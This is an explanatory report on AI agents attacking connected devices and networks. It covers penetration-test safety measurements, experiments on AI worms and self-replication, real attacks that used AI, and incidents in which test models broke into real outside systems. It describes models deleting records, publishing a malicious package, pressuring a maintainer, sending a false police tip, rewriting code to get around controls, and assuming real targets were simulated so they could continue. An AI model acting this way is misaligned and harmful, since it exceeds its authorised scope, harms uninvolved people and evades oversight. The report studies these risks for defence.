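In Ho's Stanford course project, *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, four models each spent 30 minutes looking for flaws in a simulated water-treatment plant that used Modbus. Their instructions set out rules for working safely. To measure disruption directly, a separate program checked every 20 seconds whether the plant was working and whether the chemicals in the water were at safe levels.

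| Model | Flaws found, out of 10 | Checks the plant passed | Unsafe changes to the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 8 | 17% | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 2 | 100% | 0 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 100% | 0 |

Claude Haiku would have easily won a conventional benchmark, but if a water company had hired it as a tester, the company's plant would have been out of normal operation for most of the half hour. The other three agents caused no recorded harm, but this says little about their safety because they also found little, and any agent that does almost nothing will appear safe.

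Ho's second scenario was a business website. The most successful agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini, found 8 of 11 flaws and kept the site available throughout, but it retrieved personal records 21,619 times, counting repeats. A test that checked only whether the site was still running would have missed these retrievals. An agent testing household cameras could violate privacy in a similar way by saving hours of video from someone's bedroom to prove that a camera is open.

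Each model ran only once in each scenario, so luck may explain some of the differences. The models are also smaller than those AISI and Booz Allen tested, and a stronger model might find the flaws with less disturbance. The raw counts are a better guide than Ho's combined risk score, which was 0.69 out of 1 even for the water plant runs that made no unsafe changes.

### Comparisons with people and scanners

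AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. It has timed human experts on more than a third of its shorter security tasks and estimated the times for the rest. It uses these times to rate each model by the longest tasks it can complete with 80% reliability. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these were tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the task length models could handle had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

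On every attempt, Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks that take experts eight hours or more, so these tasks can no longer show the limit of its ability. It used at most 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the number allowed on the ranges. However, six tasks are a small sample, and AISI has timed few people on them. AISI also points out that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily complete some that people find hard.

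Agents may help beginners more than experts. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, compared agents with humans for the research organisation RAND and reached the conclusion in their title. They argue that future tests need defenders who can detect and counter an attack, because simpler settings are now too easy for agents. Such tests cost more, and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

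All of these comparisons concern computers and networks in general. An expert with the manual might need only a few minutes to take control of an unauthenticated speaker, so an agent would save them little time. Someone who has never heard of a port could not do it without help, and an agent makes it possible for them.

A comparison with conventional scanners depends even more on the choice of target. In VEXA-IoT, standard tools did the scanning and looked up the flaws, and both steps worked in all 200 IoTGoat runs. The failures came later, when the model refused, wrote a faulty command or invented a result. A script written for those ten attacks would avoid these failures, so it would probably beat the agents' 94.5% success rate on IoTGoat.

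A script would lose that advantage on a device its author had not foreseen. To measure what an agent adds, testers would need to give it and a scanner the same unfamiliar devices, starting information and time limit. They would then count how many devices each identified and how many the agent controlled.

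## Whether AI could spread from device to device

The agents in these tests ran on computers that the testers provided, and did not copy themselves onto the devices they took control of. In 2026, three research teams published experiments on whether an AI agent could spread as a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help.

Mirai was small enough to run on a cheap camera, but it could not get into a device whose password was not on its fixed list. An AI worm could examine an unfamiliar device, work out how to get in and adapt its software to run there. Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026), considers such a worm a much greater threat than Mirai. But an AI worm needs a language model, which takes far more memory and computing power than Mirai did.

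A model consists mainly of parameters, which are numbers set during training. Each usually takes up two bytes, so a model with 26 billion parameters needs 52 GB of memory. Storing each parameter in half a byte cuts this to 13 GB but somewhat reduces the model's quality. A cheap TV box may have 4 GB of memory, and Android uses part of that.

A much smaller model would fit but may not be capable enough. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran a model with 1 billion parameters on a small home computer with 4 GB of memory, giving it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. The model followed the rules and interpreted "about a third" as 33, but it also tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. This was one informal test, but a model that makes such mistakes would probably struggle with the many steps needed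 to copy itself.

A worm could get its computing power from several places, and each has its own weakness.

| Where the model runs | Main difficulty | What would cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| On each infected device | Few devices have enough memory | Cleaning every device |
| Split across a group of infected devices | It is slow, and the whole group must stay connected | Losing part of the group |
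| On infected computers with powerful graphics processors | Few homes have one | Cleaning those computers |
| On the attacker's own server | The attacker has to pay for it | Seizing the server |
| On a company's AI service | The company can monitor requests and refuse them | Closing the account |

### Anthropic's TV boxes

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Zhou and Freeman tested several parts of the problem separately for Anthropic. To find out whether cheap hardware could run a useful model at all, they split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 and had 4 GB of memory each. According to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), each box held two of the model's layers, the stages of calculation that a model works through in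 order.

Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, writing 1,500 tokens, slightly more than the average VEXA-IoT attack used, would take over an hour. The researchers divided and installed the model themselves, so the experiment shows that such boxes can run a fairly capable model, but not that a model could install itself on them.

The boxes were also on one local network. Few homes have 15 of them, so a worm would have to link boxes in different homes. If each link added a twentieth of a second, every token would take 0.75 seconds longer and the speed would fall to about 0.30 tokens a second. Reliability would be a bigger problem, because if each box is on and connected 95% of the time, all 15 are available at once only 46% of the time (0.95^15).

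量子位 reports the researchers' estimate that a botnet the size of Kimwolf, with 2 million boxes in groups of 15, could run about 133,000 copies of the model. The article puts their combined output at 80,000 tokens a second, equal to about 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but 133,000 groups at 0.39 tokens a second would produce only about 52,000. Even the higher figure is modest for 2 million devices. The system would appeal to an attacker because nobody could shut it down from one place, which Zhou and Freeman see as the main danger of such a worm.

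### Setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware

Once a worm can run software on a new device, it has to get a model working there. The steps depend on the processor and operating system, so a fixed script may fail on a device its author did not expect. Zhou and Freeman had Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, try to set up another small model on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight.

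That result doesn't show how reliably it worked on each type. In a test of repeated attempts, Qwen's success rate began at 45%. The researchers then let each copy leave notes for the next about what it had tried and which errors it had met. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that success rose to as much as 84% in later generations. 量子位 gives a range of 61% to 84% for those generations, so the benefit varied. The model's parameters stayed the same, and later copies did better because they started with more information.

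The researchers also let Qwen query Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, for advice, but this was less useful than a record of earlier failures. According to 量子位, the advice did not help, because Qwen could not come up with useful questions when it got stuck.

### Eight simulated devices

The experiment closest to a worm used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices, on a network isolated by a firewall. The researchers placed the worm on one machine. It had to find the others, connect to them through a debug interface that required no login, copy its files to them, get a model running and start the next copy.

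GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. With only five trials, the true rate of reaching all eight could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Of the open-weight models tested, whose parameters anyone can download, only GLM-5.2 completed the whole cycle. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

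However, GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. It was too big for the simulated devices, so it directed the work from a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, an older and much weaker model, on each device. Switching off the server would presumably have stopped the spread. Even Llama might be too big for a real TV box, since 8 billion parameters at half a byte each would fill all 4 GB of the box's memory. Saxton quotes the researchers' conclusion that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

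Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They expect worms carrying their own small model may be possible soon after. They call the date a rough estimate, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Progress could also be faster than the historical rate, as it was when the largest models outpaced AISI's estimate for security tasks.

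A small model that matched GLM-5.2 would remove the need for a separate server only if the infected devices could run it. A model with 30 billion parameters needs 15 GB even at half a byte per parameter, so it would have to run on a group of TV boxes or on something more powerful. At 0.39 tokens a second, it would also take far longer than GLM-5.2 on a server to do the same work.

### Was the experiment built to succeed?

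Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, wrote on X, "The experiment was engineered to succeed." As Nolan reports, he objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents were explicitly told to spread, and that access to the machines was "deliberately left unauthenticated". He also argued that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv raised similar objections, according to The Dispute Index, while Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the study as a reminder to watch for such thresholds.

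Kurtzer is right that this was not self-replication in the strict sense, because the model that directed the copying stayed on its server. He is also right that an agent told to spread is not evidence that an AI would decide to spread on its own. But a criminal who released a worm would give it that instruction, so the objection about agency is much weaker against the study as a warning about crime.

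The open debug interface also made the task easier. A worm normally has to find and exploit a weakness before it can run software on a new machine, and the interface removed nearly all of that work. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge this and treat their result as an upper bound on real-world success.

An open debug interface is realistic for cheap TV boxes, as Kimwolf's spread showed, but not for most other products. A worm also couldn't spread through many unauthenticated devices, because their open interfaces don't let anyone install software.

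The test also assumed that every machine could reach the others. Real TV boxes are mostly in separate homes, behind routers, and many proxy companies have since closed the route that Kimwolf used to reach them. Without a similar route, a worm in one home could infect the other boxes there but not spread to other homes. This seems a more serious limit on Anthropic's result than the missing login, because missing logins are common, unlike easy paths between homes.

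To spread to a protected device, an AI worm would need to break in, and open-weight models are getting better at that. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, can build complete exploits, programs that use a flaw to gain access, without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got around its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The authors work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. The exploit finding suggests that a large open-weight model can now do the step that the TV box study left out, but it doesn't show the same model completing the whole cycle.

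### The Toronto worm

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that connected devices can spread even if they have too little memory to run its AI model. The worm, built mainly at the University of Toronto, uses an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one graphics processor (GPU) with 80 GB of memory. When the worm infects a computer with a suitable GPU, it installs a copy of the model there. When it infects a weaker machine, such as a connected device, that machine sends queries to an infected GPU computer and acts on the answers.

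The researchers tested the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and connected devices. Each machine had at least one planted weakness, such as outdated software or an insecure setting. The worm started on one machine with no information about the rest and ran for seven days without human help. The team repeated this 15 times.

In an average run, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator rights on 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the 33-machine network. The longest chain of copies had seven generations. The paper describes the 23.1 machines as 73.8% of the network, but the correct figure is 70%. Dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 weaknesses gives 73.8%.

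Single attacks often failed. The newsletter Import AI (2026) puts the overall success rate of a full attack at about 37%. If this figure describes individual attempts, it is consistent with the worm reaching 62% of the machines, because copies of the worm kept returning to machines they had failed to take over. A worm can keep retrying in this way as long as nobody reacts to the failed attempts.

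Guan and colleagues argue that models of this size reason well enough for such work but lack specialist knowledge, although they had been judged too weak in earlier evaluations. The researchers therefore designed the harness to supply relevant information at each stage. The worm also read published advisories to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. This matters for connected devices, which may go without updates for years. Defenders can stop a conventional worm by patching the few flaws it was written to use, but an adaptive worm can look for others.

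The test favoured the worm in other ways. Every machine had weaknesses, and none ran software that actively detected or blocked attacks. The researchers say that real networks would mix vulnerable machines with well-protected ones. At the start, the worm also used GPU computers outside the network, which the experiment treated as victims of an earlier stage. The researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore considers the results stronger evidence of adaptation than of an ability to spread unnoticed. It also says that patching, network segmentation and isolating infected machines would still interrupt the worm.

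The averages combine all types of machine, so they don't show how well the worm did on connected devices alone. The simulated devices were virtual machines running ordinary operating systems, whereas a real light bulb may have no room for the worm's software. Few homes contain a GPU with 80 GB of memory, so in a house the worm would probably depend on an infected computer elsewhere. If the router blocked the connection to that computer, the worm couldn't plan attacks from the household's devices. This design would be better suited to an office or university with many powerful computers.

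The experiment also showed why such research needs strict containment. Several times, the agent rewrote its own code after a failed attack or copy, sometimes to get around security controls on the test machines. The researchers had expected that any safeguard inside those machines could fail, so they enforced the limits from the host computers, which the agent could not access. They also left operational details out of the paper. David Lie, a Toronto professor not directly involved in the study, told Scientific American that the work was a "wake-up call" to develop defences quickly.

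### Palisade's servers

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested whether a model could break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there. The targets' web applications contained deliberately planted flaws. An agent had to find and exploit the flaw, obtain login details, and start a server running the model with a copy of the harness and instructions. A successful copy could then attack another target.

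| Model directing the attack | Model it copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own parameters | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own parameters | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% |

The two Qwen models fully copied themselves, which GLM-5.2 did not do in Anthropic's test. Claude and GPT could not, because their parameters are not public, so their scores measure how well a stronger model can carry out the steps. The smaller Qwen model, from a newer generation, beat one more than four times its size. This partly supports Anthropic's expectation that small models will catch up, but its 27 billion parameters are still far too many for a single TV box.

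Whether a worm spreads depends as much on how many vulnerable targets it can reach as on its success rate against each. At a success rate of 33%, the chance of three successful copies in a row would be under 4% if each copy attacked only one target. But a copy that attacked four targets would succeed 1.3 times on average, so the number of copies would grow.

Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, told The Guardian that the test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases". In remarks quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, he saw value in the research but thought the results might look far less alarming in a company with even moderate monitoring. This criticism also applies to the Toronto network, but it applies less to households, which seldom monitor their networks. However, Palisade's targets were servers, so its success rates don't show how a model would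 do against a camera or a TV box.

Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would look suspicious. This is a good argument against the spread of the largest models, but Qwen3.6-27B would take up only about 13.5 GB at half a byte per parameter. Uploading it from a home at 20 megabits a second would take an hour and a half, and a worm might instead download the model from a public website. Large transfers are one sign defenders can look for.

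### How quickly a worm could grow

Zhou and Freeman expect the number of devices infected by such a worm to double within days. If the number starts at one and doubles every three days, and the worm never runs out of targets, 2^(t/3) devices are infected after t days. Reaching a million devices takes about 20 doublings, or 60 days.

The three-day doubling time is an assumption, but the speed of the TV boxes gives a rough check on it. A group of 15 boxes producing 0.39 tokens a second can write about 101,000 tokens in three days. To double in that time, the group has to infect 15 more boxes, which leaves about 6,700 tokens for each. That might be enough for a box with an open debug interface, but it would probably be far too little for a device that the worm first had to reverse-engineer. The calculation also ignores the time the model needs to read its input.

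Cleaning infected devices slows the growth. If the number of infected devices doubles every three days without cleaning, each one infects an average of ln 2 ÷ 3, or 0.231, others per day. If owners or internet providers clean a device after L days on average, it first infects 0.231 × L others, a figure epidemiologists call the reproduction number, R. The worm dies out if R is below 1, which happens when L is less than 3 ÷ ln 2, or about 4.3 days.

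| Average time until cleaning | R | What happens | Time to reach a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.69 | Infections halve every 6.8 days | Never |
| 4.3 days | 1.0 | Infections stay about level | Never |
| 7 days | 1.6 | Infections double every 7.9 days | 157 days |
| 14 days | 3.2 | Infections double every 4.3 days | 87 days |
| 30 days | 6.9 | Infections double every 3.5 days | 70 days |
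| No cleaning | No limit | Infections double every 3 days | 60 days |

The table describes averages, but chance matters a great deal at first. If infections and cleaning happen at random and at constant rates, and cleaning takes seven days on average, an outbreak that starts with a single device has a 62% chance of dying out by luck. With ten infected devices at the start, the chance is below 1%. A worm is therefore much easier to stop in its first days than after it has established itself.

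Growth also slows as a worm runs out of devices to infect. If only 1 million were vulnerable and nobody cleaned them, the worm would infect half of them by about day 60 and 90% by day 69. Securing devices in advance works like vaccination. If infected devices were cleaned after seven days, securing just over 38% of the vulnerable devices would bring R below 1, provided the worm still wasted attempts on the secured ones.

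Cleaning a cheap TV box within 4.3 days would be difficult. The owner may notice nothing wrong, and the maker may offer no updates. If the debug interface stays open, the worm can infect the box again. Reinfection doesn't change the model's 4.3-day threshold, but someone would have to keep cleaning the same boxes until the worm was gone.

To stop a worm, infected devices must be clean again within about 1.44 times its doubling time, on average, so a faster worm leaves defenders less time. Kimwolf recovered to 2 million devices within a couple of days. If it had started from a single device, it would have doubled every 2.3 hours, and devices would have had to be clean again within 3.3 hours on average to stop it. An AI worm is unlikely to spread that fast, especially on unfamiliar products, because it would need more tokens to work out each new one.

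## What has happened outside the laboratory

In 2026, attackers used AI to get into firewalls, company websites and office networks, and AI models being tested broke into the systems of companies uninvolved in the tests. None of the best-documented cases involved an AI agent taking over somebody else's unauthenticated connected device. The closest were a campaign against more than 600 firewalls with weak passwords and a failed attempt to get past the password on a water company's industrial gateway. Azdoufal reached thousands of other people's DJI vacuums with an AI agent's help, but DJI's server had checked who was connecting, so the access was authenticated.

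The count may be zero partly because incidents go unnoticed. Companies investigate break-ins, and in two of the main cases investigators learned the details because the attackers had left their own files or control panels open on the internet. If a stranger's agent watched an open camera or changed the music on a speaker, its requests would look like the owner's, and few households keep records that could show the difference.

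### More than 600 firewalls

A FortiGate is a firewall that controls traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how a Russian-speaking attacker, or a very small group, got into more than 600 of them in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The firewalls' management pages were open to the internet and required only a password, so the attacker tried commonly reused passwords. Amazon's investigators saw no sign that the attacker had used a flaw in the product.

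These firewalls had authentication, but it was weak. If the owners had also required a code from the administrator's phone, guessing the password would not have been enough to log in.

The attacker used at least two commercial AI services. One wrote tools and drew up attack plans with time estimates and expected success rates. The other helped when the attacker was stuck inside a network. The attacker once gave an AI service a full list of a victim's computers, with working logins, and asked how to reach the rest. Scripts that showed signs of being written by AI handled repetitive tasks, such as searching for firewalls, sorting the stolen settings and listing targets inside each network.

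A firewall's settings can contain recoverable passwords for remote workers and a map of the internal network. The attacker used this information to enter office networks through the normal remote-access service. At several organisations, the attacker copied the complete database of staff logins and targeted backup servers. AWS thinks this may have been preparation for a ransomware attack, since a company that has lost its backups is more likely to pay.

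Harder attacks usually failed. The attacker recorded in notes that owners had already patched some services and closed some ports, and that some flaws did not apply to the software in use. For one victim, the attacker admitted that the main targets were "well-protected". According to AWS, the AI produced technically accurate commands, but the attacker could not adapt when conditions differed from the plan, and moved on to easier victims.

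This suggests that a person was carrying out the AI's plans by hand. The campaign is therefore good evidence that AI helps an unskilled attacker work at scale, but weaker evidence of how an agent, which can revise its own approach, would have handled the same obstacles.

AWS judged, partly from the style of the code, that AI had written the tools. Some comments, for example, only repeated the name of a function. That would be weak evidence alone, since people write such comments too, but the attacker had also left AI-generated attack plans on the same publicly accessible server.

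### A water utility in Monterrey

Claude did more of the work itself in a series of break-ins at Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. Gambit Security recovered the attacker's materials and asked Dragos, a specialist in industrial systems, to examine one victim, the water and drainage utility of the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 recovered files, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written. Claude planned the intrusion and built and ran the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models analysed the stolen data and wrote up the results in Spanish.

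The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to gather information about it. The recovered material contains no sign that the attacker was looking for industrial equipment. Claude found a server that connected the office computers to the systems that monitor and control the water equipment. Although it had no specific information about industrial systems, it recognised what the server was for and marked it as an important target. Dragos says this happened within hours of the office break-in and would normally take a person considerably longer.

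Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation. The server's control page was accessible from inside the office network and required a single password. Claude compiled a list of default passwords and others based on information about the utility, then ran an automated guessing attack. None of the passwords worked, and Dragos found no further sign that the attacker had got into the control network.

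In this case, with little direction, an AI agent found an industrial device, identified it and studied its interface, but failed to log in. If the page had been open without a login, like the control screens that Rodda and Mavroudis found on the internet, Claude might have been able to read data from the water system and perhaps change its settings.

Claude's main tool was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, built on publicly known techniques. Claude kept revising it in response to failures. A separate system for controlling infected computers went from a basic version to one fit for serious use within two days. Dragos concludes that AI shortened the work and made it easier for an intruder who knew nothing about industrial equipment to notice it, but gave the attacker no new industrial capability.

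That conclusion may not hold for newer models. Booz Allen's agents moved physical equipment in a laboratory, and the models used against the utility are now several releases old. Dragos, which sells monitoring, also argues that passwords, patches and separate networks are becoming less effective without it. In this case the password stopped the attack, but the argument is stronger for a utility with dozens of password-protected pages, because an agent needs only one weak password.

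### Break-ins at about $50 each

A campaign disclosed in October 2026 gives the best evidence on what such attacks cost. It targeted websites, mainly online shops, so its evidence about devices is only indirect.

The attacker used Cairn, a free program that coordinates AI agents. An operator gives Cairn a starting point and a goal. The agents alternate between recording what they discover on a shared board and deciding what to do next. A person can add hints to the board, but doesn't have to. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) explains how researchers at the security company NorForge came to watch the agents work. Many operators had put Cairn's browser-based control panel on the internet without a login. The researchers found more than 20 open panels that probably belonged to criminals. They also found panels belonging to legitimate penetration testers, which exposed their clients' weaknesses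 to anyone who looked.

Fourteen of the panels appeared to belong to one Chinese-speaking group or individual, and together they held over 1,100 attack projects. The tasks seem to have come from an automated feed that also selected the targets. A typical task listed real shopping sites in four countries, already sorted by traffic and checked to confirm that customers could place orders.

*Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* (Colliander, 2026), which draws on a Reuters investigation, reports that the campaign began on 25 September. In roughly three weeks the agents tried more than 1,200 websites and got into those of over 100 companies, including the manufacturers Deere and Cummins. Researchers estimated the total cost at about $5,000, according to *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). That is about $4 per attempt and $50 per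 success, so an attacker can afford to fail in around 92% of attempts, as happened here.

Using an agent to take over 2 million TV boxes at $50 each would cost $100 million, and Kimwolf's operators took over that many with a script. But an attacker needs an agent only once for each type of product, to work out how it takes commands. A script can then control every other device of that type. If it cost $50 to work out one model of camera and 10,000 of those cameras were reachable, the agent would add half a cent per camera to the cost of the attack.

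### What governments reported

Cairn is one of several programs that US officials call agentic offensive frameworks, which use AI agents to automate stages of an attack. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, said in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. It declined to tell a reporter how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

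The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) followed on 5 December. "Super intelligence" here means ordinary AI, and Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that an executive order requires agencies to use the term. The FBI did not name the victims or culprits. It said that attackers had used ARTEX and similar frameworks since at least October for steps from reconnaissance to data theft. Signs of an AI agent included very fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests, and immediate use of any login the agent discovered.

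The activity described in the FBI's warning was aimed at web applications, login systems and cloud accounts. The warning mentions "multiple critical infrastructure sectors", but the FBI counts government and law enforcement among those sectors, so the phrase does not necessarily mean attacks on power stations or pumps. The attackers' scripts tried common passwords on many accounts. According to the FBI, AI-driven attacks combine several minor configuration mistakes to gain administrative control. Logins did stop some requests. The recovered files included refusals from servers that required the sender to sign in first.

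The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reported a marked rise in such attacks in late November. According to CyberScoop, the centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. CISA agrees that the frameworks change neither the techniques attackers use nor the weaknesses they look for. Eliassen (2026) reports in *Advarer* that a hacker in Romania, using an open-source agent, a web browser and an ordinary Mac, found an access key at a financial company in under six minutes.

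Familiar techniques can still have new consequences when they become cheap. If an agent can learn to operate an unusual building controller for a few dollars, the controller's obscurity protects it much less.

### Refrigerators in French supermarkets

In October 2026, attackers interfered with refrigeration at roughly 700 French supermarkets. *Supermarket Refrigeration Attack Widens to Copeland, Dixell Controllers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the affected controllers included Copeland and Dixell products. According to the security company DomainTools, the attacks had reached many other European countries by early November and spoiled food. It has not been established whether the attackers used AI, so these shouldn't be counted as AI attacks.

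The cause is disputed too. DomainTools blames default passwords and controllers reachable from the internet, while Sekoia's *The Cold Chain on Fire* points to Danfoss controllers without the latest security updates. Both could be right, since the attackers may have got into different stores in different ways. France formally attributes the intrusions to a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, while other claims attribute them to the hacker groups NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest.

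If DomainTools' explanation is right, these controllers, like the cameras that Mirai infected, had a login that anyone could look up. Attackers have been able to write scripts for such devices for a decade, so the scale of an attack is poor evidence that AI was involved.

### Tests that reached real systems

In other cases, nobody intended a real break-in. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had entered the systems of outside organisations, and it later disclosed a fourth.

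All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target and retrieve hidden text. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also failed to list which systems the model was allowed to attack. The models ran without the cyber safeguards of the public versions. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

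| Model | What led it to real systems | What it did there |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It could not abort its task | Broke into outside organisations |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company had a name like the fictional target's | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It found credentials that gave it internet access | Published a malicious software package, then entered a security company's database |
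| Unreleased research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into unrelated systems near the target's address, until it recognised a real company |

In at least two of these incidents, models used exposed passwords and keys to get into other systems. Fifteen outside systems installed Mythos 5's package, and probably all of them were scanners that security companies use to examine new software. One scanner leaked a login, which Mythos 5 used to enter the company's database. The research model used access tokens and passwords to get into a neighbouring system. None of the four incidents involved connected devices.

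Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet was simulated. It withdrew that explanation after a longer investigation, and now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue and were willing to risk harm to finish the task.

The change of mind rests partly on a comparison with other copies of Mythos 5. Anthropic showed them the results the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly written this in only three cases, about 1%. At one point it wrote that publishing the package on a real repository would not be acceptable, then decided it was fairly confident the repository was simulated.

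Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. When extra signs that the system was real appeared just before the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that the system might be real in about 88% of replays, compared with about 11% without them. It went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the extra signs. The model abandoned its route to the real repository in every replay only when the output included an explicit statement that the server was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

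The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth made different mistakes. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often in replays with clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was working in a replica. It eventually stopped on its own, but it did so in only 5.5% of replays from that point, so it may have stopped by chance.

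These replays are limited because they begin partway through an attack, and a model is more likely to continue something it has already started. Anthropic was also examining its own products, though it has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate with access to the records. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

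An incident at AISI suggests that a mistaken belief that the target is simulated can't explain every attack. In a July test with internet access, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. Its October account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, describes replays in which the researchers told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. In Anthropic's replays, a plain statement did change the model's behaviour, so telling an agent the truth about its target may help only in some situations.

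In October Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, whose system marked it as spam.

### Why an ordinary goal can lead to unauthorised access

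People seldom state the limits of a request because another person would understand them. Someone who asks for music in the study means their own speaker in their own study. An agent receives only the words, and "play music on the speaker" doesn't exclude the speaker next door. The instructions in Anthropic's four incidents also left limits unstated, and the models assumed whatever allowed them to continue.

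An agent that targets the wrong device may get no error from the network. If a neighbour's speaker on a shared network has no authentication, it accepts the agent's request and reports success, just as the owner's speaker would. The agent can easily take this as a sign that it has found the right device. Opus 4.7 reasoned similarly when it treated a company as part of the exercise because it could reach the company's systems and the name seemed to fit. Being able to reach an unauthenticated device is nearly the same as being able to control it, so the temptation to infer permission is greater.

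Besides blocking access, a request for a password that the user never supplied gives an agent reason to question whether the device is the user's. An open device gives no such warning. An agent may also ignore the warning when there is one. Knight's agent tried common passwords on his router without being asked, and an agent trained to overcome errors may treat a refused login as one more error.

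The risk is greater when the agent can't finish the task. If the user's speaker is unplugged and an identical one in the next flat responds, an agent that must either succeed or keep trying will probably use the neighbour's. Anthropic's research model began attacking neighbouring systems after its target had shut down. When the researchers replayed that moment and told the model it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it gave up within four steps every time.

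Stating a boundary helps, but the effect can fade quickly. In replays of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The table shows how often the model stopped.

| Steps the model took between the reminder and the harmful action | Replays in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder given | 0% |

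The result suggests that a one-sentence instruction is an unreliable way to restrain an agent during a task with hundreds of steps. It doesn't show that an owner's instructions generally stop working after three steps, because the model was already well into an attack. A limit given at the start might work better, since the agent would have no earlier choices to stay consistent with.

Anthropic expects such behaviour to be unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out an attack and the usual safeguards are on. That expectation is reasonable for break-ins at companies but less reassuring for open devices, because an agent can take control of one without doing anything that resembles an attack. For example, a safeguard that looks for stolen passwords or malicious code would miss a request to turn up someone else's heating, which contains neither.

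## Protecting devices and the networks they sit on

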